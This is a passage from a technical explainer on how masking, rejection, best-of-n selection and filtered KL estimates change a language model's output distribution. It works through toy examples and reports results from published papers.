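Masking makes the smallest possible change at each step, but not over the whole output. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) describes masking as a repeated projection: of all next-token distributions that avoid the forbidden tokens, the masked one has the lowest KL divergence from the model's. The divergence over a whole output is the sum of the average divergences at each step, and those averages depend on which tokens came earlier. With masking, the divergence is zero at the first token, then 2.30 nats after A and 0.11 after B, which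 averages 1.42. The filtered policy shifts the first token towards B, which adds 0.45 nats. Most of its outputs then avoid the large divergence after A, so the second token adds only 0.42 on average, for a total of 0.87.

### Masks built from grammars

Masking is the usual way to make a model write valid JSON (a common data format), database queries or program code. A grammar defines which texts are valid. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes the standard procedure: a parser takes the text so far and returns the tokens that the grammar allows next. Checking the whole vocabulary at every step can be slow, so the method in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) computes in advance which tokens fit each parser state. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) say in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable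 Proposals* that both the popular open-source tools and commercial services such as OpenAI's API use such masks.

In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) were the first to formally describe the resulting bias in language models. They asked Mixtral-8x7B for a binary string that ends with a 1, which it produced about 90% of the time without a mask. They then used a mask to enforce a grammar that allows 00000 and every five-digit string starting with 1. With the mask, only 30% of the strings ended in 1.

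The model was about equally likely to start with 0 or 1, and the grammar allows both. But after a 0, the only valid string is 00000, which doesn't follow the prompt. In the paper's illustration, the unmasked model would stop after five zeros with a probability of only 10⁻⁸, but the mask forces it to stop there. The bias doesn't depend on such extreme probabilities. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same grammar to a model that picks 0 and 1 evenly at every step. Each of the 17 valid strings should have probability 1/17, but masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2.

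### The correcting weight

The likelihood of a masked output is easy to calculate. At each position the sampler divides the chosen token's probability by the kept mass, α, so over n tokens:

masked probability of x = π(x) / (α₁ × α₂ × … × αₙ)

The sampler already computes the kept mass at each step, so an operator can log these values. Subtracting the sum of their logarithms from the model's logprob for the output gives the exact logprob under masking. In the example, the kept masses for the A output are 1 and 0.1, so its probability under masking is 0.06/(1 × 0.1) = 0.6.

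The filtered policy divides π(x) by Z instead, and Z is hard to compute even for very simple rules. Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, prove this for the rule that an output must have exactly L tokens. Their model writes random bits as a proposed solution to a logic puzzle, then stops if the bits solve the puzzle and writes an extra token if they don't. Z is the chance that the model stops at the required length, which equals the share of bit strings that are solutions, so computing Z would give the number of solutions. Counting them is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose answers are easy to check. The filter in this proof only counts tokens, whereas Kim and colleagues' proof relied on a filter that checks solutions.

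Some cases remain easy. If the rule only fixes how the text begins, the system can start generating from those words. If the model's next token depends only on a small summary of the text so far, as in a Markov model that uses the last few tokens, a standard algorithm can compute Z for many rules. Diffusion language models, which fill in many positions at once, are another exception because they predict each position separately within a step. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) proves that a sampler can draw exactly from one step's predictions, restricted to any rule that a machine with a fixed number of states can check.

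For ordinary language models, masked samples can still be corrected without knowing Z. The masked probability is π(x) divided by the product of kept masses, and the filtered probability is proportional to π(x). Multiplying the masked probability by that product therefore recovers the filtered policy, up to a constant:

weight of x = α₁ × α₂ × … × αₙ

In the example, the A output has weight 0.1 and the B output 0.9. The weighted probabilities are 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, the same as the model's probabilities for these outputs. Dividing each by their sum, 0.42, gives 14% and 86%. The sum is Z, and it is also the average weight of a masked sample. Masked samples can therefore give an unbiased estimate of Z even when rejection would almost never succeed. If the mask lets through an output that breaks the rule, that output has weight zero.

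The simplest use of the weights is importance sampling, in which the system draws several masked outputs and delivers one of them with probability proportional to its weight. In the example, this reduces the share of A outputs from 60% to 41% with two draws and to 17% with ten. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun et al., 2025) points out that the number of draws needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the KL divergence from the target distribution to the masked one.

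### Learning from earlier samples

The bias would disappear if the sampler multiplied each next token's probability by the chance that the model, sampling without masking, would satisfy the rule after choosing that token. Park and colleagues call this chance the expected future grammaticality. Masking replaces it with 1 for every allowed token and 0 for all others.

Their algorithm, ASAp, starts with those values and improves them after each sample. It works backwards through the sampled text, replacing the estimate at each position with the average of the estimates for the possible next tokens, weighted by the model's probabilities. In the two-token example, one sample that starts with A lowers the estimate for A from 1 to 0.1. The next draw picks A with probability 0.06/(0.06 + 0.4) = 13%. Once a sample has also started with B, both estimates are exact and the probability of picking A is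 14%. The estimates never fall below the true values and, as the paper proves, converge to them.

ASAp can converge very slowly on longer outputs. The tests drew 2,000 samples from Mistral-7B on each of 15 string-manipulation problems, 15 problems about operations on bits and 6 sentence-parsing problems. ASAp had a lower error against the target distribution than masking on the string problems (1.24 versus 2.26) and the bit problems (0.80 versus 1.85), but a higher one on parsing (0.16 versus 0.11). On one string problem, ASAp produced 1,588 correct programs and masking produced 12. On another, where ASAp was still far from the target, it produced 69 and masking produced 363. Across the string problems that both methods could solve, ASAp was correct 73% less often.

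ASAp draws every sample with a mask, so its early samples are biased. The method in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* also learns from dead ends but rejects invalid outputs, so even its first accepted sample is exact. In a test that required 100 valid XML files, this method needed 440 attempts, while plain rejection did not produce 100 in 2,000 attempts.

The same paper tested Llama-3.1-8B on Spider, a benchmark of questions to be turned into database queries. Masking answered 52.5% of the questions correctly. The exact sampler answered 57.8% correctly and needed an average of 1.11 attempts per question. Plain rejection was equally accurate but needed 2.06 attempts. The exact sampler works less well when a violation only shows up late in a text, because each failure then rules out very little. For one of the harder grammars, no exact sampler obtained 100 valid outputs from the Qwen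 models within the limit.

### Sequential Monte Carlo

Importance sampling wastes effort, since it finishes every output before it uses the weights. Sequential Monte Carlo uses them while the text is still being written. The version that Loula and colleagues built keeps a set of partial outputs, called particles, and repeats a cycle of steps:

1. Extend each particle by one token drawn from the masked distribution.
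2. Multiply each particle's weight by the kept mass at that position.
3. If a few particles hold most of the weight, draw a new set from the current one in proportion to the weights, then make the weights equal.

Suppose six of ten particles start with A and four with B. After the second token, each A particle has weight 0.1 and each B particle has weight 0.9, for totals of 0.6 and 3.6. A new set of ten will contain 1.4 A particles on average. In a longer text, the copies of the B particles would continue in different ways, and less computation would go into unpromising beginnings.

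The weights can also include checks that are too slow to run for every token in the vocabulary. For data-science code, the system runs the partial program on a test case and drops the particle if it crashes. For planning problems, where the model must state an agent's goal in a formal language, the system simulates a known plan and checks whether the result fits the stated goal.

With ten particles and Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on Spider was 55.9% with masking, 59.7% with the correcting weight alone and 62.0% with the full method. On the planning problems, the weight alone made no significant difference (8.6% and 8.3%), while the full method reached 41.9%. Most of the largest gains therefore came from the slow checks and the resampling. Loula and colleagues call the gains from the weights modest and suggest that masking may distort code and similar formats less than ordinary prose.

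The slow checks rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token. Generating ten particles also takes more computation than generating one output, although a graphics processor can generate them in parallel.

### Rules that are slow to check

Some rules are defined by a program that checks whether a piece of text is still acceptable, rather than by a grammar. Building a mask for such a rule requires running the program on each of 100,000 or more tokens at every position. The adaptive weighted rejection sampling of Lipkin and colleagues avoids this by drawing a token from the model and checking only that one. If the token fails, the sampler removes it, rescales the remaining probabilities and draws again. The first token to pass follows exactly the masked distribution, and finding it usually takes only two or three checks.

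This leaves the kept mass unknown, and sequential Monte Carlo needs it for the weights. The sampler therefore continues until a second token passes, which may be the same one, and calculates

estimate of kept mass = (1 − r) / (n + 1)

Here r is the total probability of the tokens rejected before the first token is accepted, and n is the number of rejections in both rounds. For the step after A in the example, the true kept mass is 0.1. With probability 0.9, the first draw is the forbidden token, and the estimate is 0.1/2 = 0.05. With probability 0.09, the forbidden token comes up only in the second round, and the estimate is 1/2. With probability 0.01, it never comes up, and the estimate is 1. The average is 0.045 + 0.045 + 0.01 = 0.1, which matches the true kept mass. Unbiased estimates are enough for sequential Monte Carlo to converge to the right distribution.

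The table shows the results with Llama 3.1 8B models. "Masked" means one output from the masked distribution, "rejection" means ten complete outputs with the invalid ones discarded, and "corrected" means sequential Monte Carlo with five particles. Scores are accuracies, except for molecules, which are scored on how drug-like they are.

| Task | No rule | Masked | Rejection | Corrected | Seconds, masked | Seconds, corrected |
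|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 5.3 |
| JSON | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 3.8 | 10.5 |
| Planning goals | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| Molecules | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Text patterns | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

On text patterns, a full mask took 6.9 seconds per output, about 50 times as long as adaptive rejection, for the same accuracy. The correction helped on three tasks and made no difference on the other two, where the check accepts a partial text only if some valid ending exists. This exact check prevents dead ends but doesn't remove the bias, as the two-token example shows. Some of the gain on those three tasks may therefore come from dropping outputs that had reached a dead end rather than from restoring the model's proportions. On database queries, rejection was about as accurate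 as the corrected sampler and took half as long (2.8 seconds).

### Cheaper corrections

Research published in 2026 mostly tries to reduce the computation these corrections require. Dang and colleagues improve the distribution from which sequential Monte Carlo draws. They first fix a flaw in ordinary masks, which can let a model keep opening brackets until it runs out of tokens. Even with 16 particles, about 5% of function calls in JSON were invalid under such a mask. A stricter mask, which also forbids tokens that leave too little room to finish, made every output valid. It took 1.10 times as long per token as unconstrained generation, compared with 1.08 times for an ordinary mask.

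They also train a hidden Markov model to imitate the language model, since future validity is easy to calculate for this much simpler model. On Spider with eight particles, the stricter mask alone raised accuracy from 67.2% to 69.0%, and adding the hidden Markov model's predictions raised it only to 69.1%. The predictions helped more with four particles, raising accuracy from 66.8% to 67.9%, but with a single particle they lowered it from 59.0% to 56.2%. In tests on function calls, using the predictions took 3 to 10 times the normal time per token.

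Özgü and colleagues estimate future validity with a much smaller model that they train once for each grammar. They draw 1,000 outputs without a mask, record which ones are valid, and fit a logistic regression that predicts validity from the parser's state and the next token. During generation, the system adds the log of the predicted probability to each allowed token's logit. On 14 grammars for bit operations, the average KL divergence from the target to the sampler was four to five times smaller than with masking. The method took 2.5 seconds per output, compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp. Results on four database queries were mixed, and plain masking came closest to the target on one of them.

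Those divergences cover only the valid outputs that the model itself produced in 1,000 draws, with each method's probabilities rescaled to sum to one over that set. The set would usually exclude strings like 00000, which the model almost never writes but a mask makes common. The figures may therefore understate how much masking changes the distribution.

*Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla et al., 2025) uses ideas from speculative decoding to allow some distortion in return for fewer repeated draws. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari et al., 2026) keeps the mask and trains the model to work well with it. The reward combines the original model's logprob for the output with a measure of how well that model can reconstruct the input from the output. *GrammarRL* computes these logprobs without the mask, because rescaling the probabilities at each step can make an unlikely output look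 likely.

After training, the model picks the most probable allowed token at each step. This scored 9.8 points higher on average than the same procedure without training, across three tasks and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. On two of the tasks, it matched or beat importance sampling and sequential Monte Carlo, which generated ten times as much text. The method doesn't recover the original model's filtered policy, but people who only want good answers may not need it to.

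### When the masked distribution is good enough

Masking and rejection give nearly the same distribution if the mask seldom removes much probability. Suppose it removes at most a fraction δ at any position and every output has at most n tokens. Then the product of kept masses lies between (1 − δ)ⁿ and 1, and so does Z, which is an average of such products. With δ = 0.0001 and n = 500, each permitted output's probability under masking is within about 5% of its probability under the filtered policy. With δ = 0.01, the bound allows a difference of a factor of about 150. A mask that bans a few rare words may therefore have little effect, but one that enforces a strict format not mentioned in the prompt may make the two distributions differ substantially.

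Operators can measure the difference from logged kept masses. For masked samples from one prompt,

KL(masked ‖ filtered) = ln(average weight) − average of ln(weight)

In the two-token example this is −0.868 + 1.424 = 0.556. The gap is zero if every output has the same weight, even a tiny one, so a low kept mass is not a problem in itself. With few samples, the formula can underestimate the gap because the samples may miss rare outputs with large weights.

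Masking is also reasonable if an application needs one valid answer quickly. The correction took about three times as long on molecules and text patterns without improving the scores. If the rules are very strict, rejection may never finish. Masking also makes it possible to compute the exact probability of a delivered output, for example for importance ratios in training, which rejecting and retrying does not.

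The filtered policy is worth the extra computation when the proportions of different outputs matter. Software testers, for example, use language models to write varied input files that exercise as much of a program as possible. In the XML test in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, files from the exact sampler caused about 7,985 lines of code to run, compared with 7,115 for masking. Proportions also matter when someone samples a model to estimate how often it gives a certain kind of answer. In the two-token example, masking would put the rate of A answers at 60% among permitted outputs, when the model's own rate is 14%.

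Masking tokens does not work for every rule. A classifier that evaluates the meaning of a finished answer cannot identify which next tokens still allow an acceptable ending, so a system that relies on one has to reject whole outputs or stop them partway.

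## Choosing the best of several outputs

A system that scores finished outputs can use best-of-n sampling instead of rejecting outputs. It generates n outputs and delivers the one with the highest score, which usually comes from a reward model or a program that checks answers. Users again receive high-scoring outputs more often than the model's logprobs imply. How much an output's probability of being delivered changes depends on how it ranks among the other outputs the model could have written.

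### The likelihood of the winner

For an output x, let F be the probability that one sample from the model scores no higher than x, and L the probability that it scores strictly lower. The highest-scoring of n samples has the same score as x if all n score no higher than x but not all score lower, which has probability Fⁿ − Lⁿ. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that this is the probability of delivering x if no other output has the same score.

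When several outputs tie, a system that picks at random among the tied draws splits this probability between them in proportion to their probabilities under the model. The total probability of all outputs with x's score is F − L, so

best-of-n probability of x = π(x) × (Fⁿ − Lⁿ) / (F − L)

The table shows this for the drinks example with two scoring rules. One ranks juice first, then tea, beer and gin. The other gives one point to any drink without alcohol and zero to the rest.

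| Output | Model | Best of 4, all ranked | Best of 4, pass or fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| "juice" | 0.150 | 0.478 | 0.227 |
| "tea" | 0.500 | 0.507 | 0.758 |
| "beer" | 0.300 | 0.015 | 0.013 |
| "gin" | 0.050 | 0.000006 | 0.002 |

In the last column, tea and juice have the same probabilities as if the system made up to four attempts, but a user whose four draws all fail gets beer or gin instead of a fallback message. Welbl and colleagues tested a toxicity filter that made up to four attempts and, if none passed, returned the least toxic output. This is equivalent to best-of-4 with all passing outputs tied for first place.

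Reward models usually give scores with many decimal places, so ties are rare, and any single long output is very improbable. L is then almost equal to F, and the formula simplifies to

best-of-n probability of x = π(x) × n × Fⁿ⁻¹

Choosing the best of n = 4 outputs makes the best possible output four times as likely as it is under the model, and an output of median quality half as likely.

The model gives π(x), but F, the share of the model's outputs for the same prompt that score no higher than x, has to be estimated by sampling. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) compared estimates of F from smaller samples with estimates from 600 samples on 5,000 prompts. With 250 samples, a statistical test found no difference for any prompt. With five samples, it found a difference for 6% of prompts, but a test on five samples misses most differences.

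Errors in estimating F matter more as n grows, because the logprob correction is ln n + (n − 1) ln F. If the true F is 0.90 and the estimate is 0.88, the correction is wrong by 0.07 nats for n = 4 and by 2.2 nats for n = 100.

### The usual formula for the KL divergence

With continuous scores, the KL divergence of best-of-n from the model depends only on n. F is an output's rank on a scale from 0 to 1, so for a random sample from the model it is equally likely to fall anywhere on that scale. The winner has the highest of n such ranks, which has density nuⁿ⁻¹ at rank u. The average of ln u under this density is −1/n. Averaging the logprob correction over winners therefore gives

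KL(best-of-n ‖ model) = ln n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula log n − (n − 1)/n gives a KL divergence from the original model of 0.64 nats for n = 4 and 1.84 nats for n = 16. Researchers can use it without computing any logprobs, and many papers have applied it to all kinds of models and scores. Beirami and colleagues proved that in general the formula gives only an upper bound on the KL divergence.

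To see why, we can lay all possible outputs end to end on a line from 0 to 1, ordered from worst to best, with each taking up a length equal to its probability. Sampling from the model means picking a random point on the line and returning the output there. Best-of-n picks n points and keeps the one furthest to the right. The KL divergence between the two distributions of points is exactly ln n − (n − 1)/n. The user sees only the output, not where the point fell within its segment. Discarding information cannot increase a KL divergence, so the divergence between the two distributions of outputs is at most this value.

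For a pass-or-fail score where half of the model's samples pass, best-of-4 fails only if all four draws fail, with probability 1/16. The true divergence is

(15/16) ln[(15/16) / 0.5] + (1/16) ln[(1/16) / 0.5] = 0.46

A deterministic model always gives the same answer, so its divergence is zero because choosing between identical answers changes nothing. The formula gives the figures in the first row below in every case.

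| Model and score | True KL, n = 4 | True KL, n = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous scores | 0.64 | 1.84 |
| Four drinks, all ranked | 0.52 | 1.54 |
| Pass or fail, half pass | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Deterministic model | 0 | 0 |

As n grows, the formula increases without limit, but the true divergence for a pass-or-fail score approaches −ln Z, which is also the divergence for a filter that retries until an output passes.

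If all outputs have different scores, the formula exceeds the true value by at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability that two samples from the model are identical. For n = 16 and a one-in-a-million chance of a repeat, the error is below 0.0005 nats. If the chance is 1%, the bound is 4.8 nats, which is too large to be useful. Beirami and colleagues tested the formula on Gemma 9B, an open model from Google, using prompts from a public instruction dataset. For prompts with few plausible answers, such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula gave values well above their more accurate estimates, even when n was about 20.

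They also propose an estimate that needs only the model's probability ε for the delivered output. With q = (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is the chance that n draws would all miss that output, the estimate is

q × [ln n + (n − 1) ln(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + (1 − q) × ln[(1 − q)/ε]

The estimate never exceeds the value given by the usual formula. They conjecture that its average never falls below the true divergence, and tens of thousands of random numerical tests support this. For a model with two equally likely outputs, one that passes and one that fails, the estimate is 0.50 nats at n = 4, while the true divergence is 0.46.

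The estimate assumes that different outputs have different scores. If thousands of different answers to a mathematics problem all count as correct, ε is tiny and the estimate is close to the usual formula, but the true divergence is still the one for pass-or-fail scoring. It is then better to estimate the pass rate and calculate the divergence from it, as in the example above.

Later work treats the expression as a bound. In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute*, Yu, Di and colleagues (2025) call the old equation a "folklore KL identity" that Beirami and colleagues corrected. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses the expression as an inequality in its proofs. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) derives bounds for a softer version of best-of-n, which favors higher-scoring candidates instead of always choosing the best one.

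### Comparisons with reinforcement learning at equal KL

Researchers often compare training methods by plotting average reward against KL divergence from the reference policy. A method looks better if it gains more reward for the same divergence, which is a rough measure of how much the model's other abilities may have changed. For a model trained with reinforcement learning, researchers estimate the divergence from the logprobs of its samples. For best-of-n, they often use the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which can overstate the divergence and make best-of-n look worse than it is.

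With the pass-or-fail score above, best-of-4 passes 94% of the time at a true divergence of 0.46 nats, and no policy can reach that pass rate with a smaller divergence. The formula gives 0.64 nats. An ideal policy from reinforcement learning with a true divergence of 0.64 nats would pass 99% of the time. Both policies achieve the best possible trade-off, and the trained one passes more often because it has moved further from the reference. But if the formula's value were used for best-of-4, the trained policy would appear to beat it at equal KL.

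The error favours reinforcement learning, so findings that best-of-n performed better still hold. Beirami and colleagues make this point about several published comparisons, whose curves they call conservative. The formula is nearly exact for long, varied outputs with continuous scores, which are common in work on reward models. It is less reliable for short answers, pass-or-fail checks and models that training has made almost deterministic.

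This defence assumes that the plot measures the reward itself. Some plots instead use the win rate, the probability that an output scores higher than a fresh sample from the reference policy, with ties counting as half a win. For continuous scores, the win rate of best-of-n is n/(n + 1), or 80% for n = 4. Beirami and colleagues show that this formula, too, gives only an upper bound in general. In the pass-or-fail example, the true win rate is 72% and the KL divergence is 0.46 nats, whereas with continuous scores a 72% win rate would correspond to only 0.33 nats. In this example, a curve drawn from the formulas for KL divergence and win rate therefore makes best-of-n look better than it is. Amini and colleagues used both formulas in their plot of win rates for a sentiment task.

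Other evidence that best-of-n is efficient doesn't rely on these plots. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that, under simplifying assumptions, best-of-n approaches the optimal policy for its divergence as outputs get longer, provided that n grows exponentially with their length. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive the largest reward gain possible at each divergence and show how to estimate it from samples of the original model. In their tests on safety and summarisation, best-of-n came close to this limit. Three common training methods, PPO, GRPO and DPO, fell well short of it. (PPO and GRPO are reinforcement learning algorithms, while DPO trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs.)

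At the same divergence, best-of-n also has a higher win rate than retrying until an output's score passes a threshold. With continuous scores, best-of-4 has a win rate of 80%, while a threshold with the same divergence has a win rate of 74%. However, a threshold that takes four draws on average has a win rate of 88%, at a higher divergence of 1.39 nats. An operator who cares only about the score per unit of computation may therefore prefer the threshold. Another alternative is to feed earlier high-scoring answers back into the prompt, which Yu and colleagues found made better use of a fixed number of draws than best-of-n on several benchmarks.

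### Training a model to imitate its own best-of-n

Best-of-n takes n times as much compute as drawing a single sample, and the model's logprobs don't give the probabilities of the outputs that best-of-n selects. Distillation addresses both problems by training a new model to imitate those outputs with a single sample. If the system delivers the new model's samples directly, the new model's logprobs give their exact probabilities, even if it imitates best-of-n imperfectly. Researchers can also use samples to estimate the new model's divergence from the reference policy, as they can for any other trained model.

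*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) shows that best-of-n sampling is a form of ordinary KL-regularised training. The optimal policy for a reward r and a penalty weight β has probabilities proportional to π(x) exp(r/β), where π is the original model. For continuous scores, the best-of-n distribution is proportional to π(x)Fⁿ⁻¹, where F is the probability that a sample from π scores no higher than x. This has the same form, with r = ln F and β = 1/(n − 1), so choosing n sets the strength of the KL penalty. The reward depends only on ranks, so rescaling the scores has no effect. It also penalises bad outputs heavily, since moving from the 1st percentile to the 2nd raises the reward as much as moving from the 50th to the 100th.

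Training can minimise the KL divergence in either direction. Fine-tuning on winning outputs can reduce the divergence from best-of-n to the new model, but it tends to spread probability too widely. Reinforcement learning can reduce the reverse divergence, from the new model to best-of-n, but it can make the model's outputs too uniform. BOND minimises a weighted average of the two. Sessa and colleagues tested this on summaries of news articles with n = 8, estimating each rank from 16 samples. Equal weights reduced both divergences and raised the ranks of the outputs about as much as minimising the reverse divergence alone.

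With a large n, training takes a lot of compute and is sensitive to errors in F. BOND avoids this by repeating a small step. The better of two best-of-2 outputs is a best-of-4 output, so ten perfect rounds of best-of-2 distillation would give best-of-1,024. The practical version compares one sample from the model being trained with two from an "anchor", a slowly updated average of the model's earlier versions. The model gets a reward of −ln 16 if its sample is worse than both anchor samples and zero otherwise. A sample of median quality is worse than both a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −(ln 16)/4 = ln 0.5, which matches ln F at the median.

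On Gemma 7B, this method achieved a higher reward for a given divergence than REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, at each of four penalty strengths. Google used the method to train several released models, including Gemma 1.1.

Amini and colleagues developed a similar method independently. They minimise only the reverse divergence and estimate F for the training prompts in advance, so a larger n requires no extra samples. They first trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews and compared four training methods across many settings. They then counted the results that no other result beat on both reward and divergence. Their method produced 50% of these, PPO 33%, DPO 10% and another best-of-n distillation method, BoNBoN, 7%. With win rate in place of reward, their method again produced 50%, but DPO came second with 42%. Simply fine-tuning on winning outputs gave a poor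 trade-off.

They also trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with n = 100. It scored significantly higher than PPO at sampling temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5 and about the same at higher ones. Actual best-of-100 sampling scored highest at every temperature, so distillation recovered only part of the gain.

### Training for the selection step

If the system will keep using best-of-n after training, the model should learn to improve the best of its n outputs rather than their average quality. A model that uses the same reliable approach every time gains little from extra attempts, while one that tries several approaches may solve the problem with one of them.

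Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, train for the win rate after selection, with the usual penalty on the model's divergence from the reference policy. They prove that the optimal policy is also the solution to an ordinary KL-regularised problem with a transformed reward. Their practical method has three steps:

1. For each training prompt, draw 100 outputs from the reference policy and use them to convert each score into a rank u between 0 and 1.
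2. Transform the rank to suit the selection step, for example with e¹⁰ᵘ for best-of-4.
3. Train with PPO on the transformed reward.

The function e¹⁰ᵘ rises from 1 for the worst output to about 22,000 for the best, with over 60% of the increase in the top tenth. BOND's ln F instead emphasises the worst outputs, because every sample from a distilled model reaches the user, whereas best-of-n discards bad samples. For safety training, Balashankar and colleagues also use a function that emphasises the lowest ranks, because an attacker can repeat a request many times and keep the most harmful answer.

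In tests on PaLM 2 models with n = 4, the method raised the win rate after selection by up to 3% for helpfulness and up to 8% for summaries, compared with the best existing method. When an attacker picks the worst answer, the gain was up to 5%. These win rates come from a larger reward model, whose choices matched human preferences only about 77% of the time.

For tasks with right or wrong answers, Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, use the pass-or-fail likelihood to derive how much each problem should count in training. In the version that learns only from correct answers, a problem that the model fails with probability p has the weight

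n pⁿ⁻¹ (1 − p) / (1 − pⁿ)

With n = 32, a problem that the model solves 1% of the time has a weight of 0.85. One that it solves half the time has a weight below one in a hundred million, because at least one of the 32 attempts will almost certainly solve it.

They trained Gemma 2B, a small open model, with several versions of the method. The table shows the best results. In the first row, a learned verifier picks one of 32 answers. In the other rows, a problem counts as solved if any attempt is correct.

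| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, verifier's choice from 32 | 26.8% | 30.8% |
| Mathematics, any of 32 correct | 60.0% | 67.0% |
| Programming, any of 16 correct | 61.6% | 67.1% |

Standard reinforcement learning lowered the programming result to 59.8% and slightly lowered the mathematics result for 32 attempts. The gain in the first row depended on training with the same verifier that later picked the answer. This training also raised the accuracy of a single answer from 22% to 26%, but did little to increase the share of problems with at least one correct answer among 32.

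*The Best of N Worlds* (2025) also addresses a decline in best-of-n quality at large n after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Its method trains the model to maximize the highest score among k samples, using a gradient estimate that is unbiased even when the samples come from an earlier version of the model.

Unlike distillation, these methods keep the selection step, so the trained model's logprobs still don't give the likelihood of delivered outputs. An operator who needs that likelihood has to estimate F again from the new model's samples. The KL penalty in InfAlign applies to the model's single samples, so it doesn't include the effect of selection on the divergence of the delivered outputs.

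## KL penalties computed on filtered samples

Trainers estimate the KL penalty in reinforcement learning from sampled outputs and their logprobs. If a filter removes some samples but the logprobs come from the unfiltered model, the estimate no longer equals the KL divergence in the training objective. In some set-ups the error cancels, but in others it rewards the model for writing more outputs that the filter rejects.

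### The objective and two estimators

For a given prompt, the trainer looks for the policy π that maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the reference policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, name three problems that the penalty should limit: drifting into unnatural language, exploiting flaws in the reward, and forgetting earlier skills.

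The usual estimate averages the log-ratio over sampled outputs. Its value for one output is known as k1:

k1 = ln [π(x) / π_ref(x)]

Single values vary widely and are often negative. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, reduced the variation by adding a term that averages to zero:

k3 = k1 + π_ref(x)/π(x) − 1

If the policy gives an output probability 0.1 and the reference gives it 0.2, k1 is −0.69 and k3, which is never negative, is 0.31. Schulman compared the two estimators on a pair of normal distributions with a true divergence of 0.005. The standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true value, and k3's was 1.4 times. At a true divergence of 0.5, k3's advantage was much smaller, with standard deviations of 2 times the true value for k1 and 1.7 times for k3.

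The extra term averages to zero because the sum of π(x) · π_ref(x)/π(x) over all outputs is the reference policy's total probability, which is 1. With a filter, the sum covers only accepted outputs and is less than 1.

### What k1 and k3 measure behind a filter

Suppose the system rejects and retries. The samples then follow the filtered policy, π(x)/Z, while the logprobs still describe π. Each log-ratio is too small by −log Z, so

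average k1 = KL(filtered policy ‖ reference) − (−log Z)

At the start of training, the policy is identical to the reference, so k1 is zero for every sample. But if the filter accepts 10% of outputs, the delivered distribution has a KL divergence of −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.3 nats from the reference.

For k3, the average of π_ref(x)/π(x) over accepted samples is Z_ref/Z, where Z_ref is the probability that a sample from the reference policy passes the filter. Therefore

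average k3 = average k1 + Z_ref/Z − 1

The two averages agree only if training has left the acceptance probability unchanged. Amos (2026), in *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions*, points out that k3 also estimates the extended KL divergence, which allows for distributions that don't sum to one by adding the difference between their totals. The accepted parts of the two policies are such distributions, with totals Z and Z_ref. The PyTorch documentation page *k3_kl_token_estimate* warns that k3 estimates neither KL divergence when the tokens come from a source other than the distribution being scored.

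The table shows three cases in which training changes only how often outputs pass the filter. The relative probabilities among accepted outputs stay the same, as do those among rejected outputs. All values are in nats.

| Z_ref | Z | Average k1 | Average k3 | KL(policy ‖ reference) | KL(filtered policy ‖ reference) | KL(filtered policy ‖ filtered reference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.30 | 0 |
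| 0.5 | 0.1 | −1.61 | 2.39 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.31 | 1.76 | 2.30 | 0 |

In the last row, the model has learned to produce answers that pass the filter. Users receive the same mixture of answers as before, with fewer retries, but both estimators show a substantial change.

The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* notes that practitioners watch the KL curve during training and take a very large value as a sign of a bug or a broken model. When samples are filtered, a flat curve near zero doesn't rule out a problem. A negative average over many samples suggests a filter or a mismatch between the sampler and the logprobs, since a true KL divergence can't be negative. A negative average over a small batch is less informative. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) points out that the plain sample estimate can be negative even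 without a filter.

### Three divergences to choose from

The last three columns of the table are all reasonable things to want, and they track different risks.

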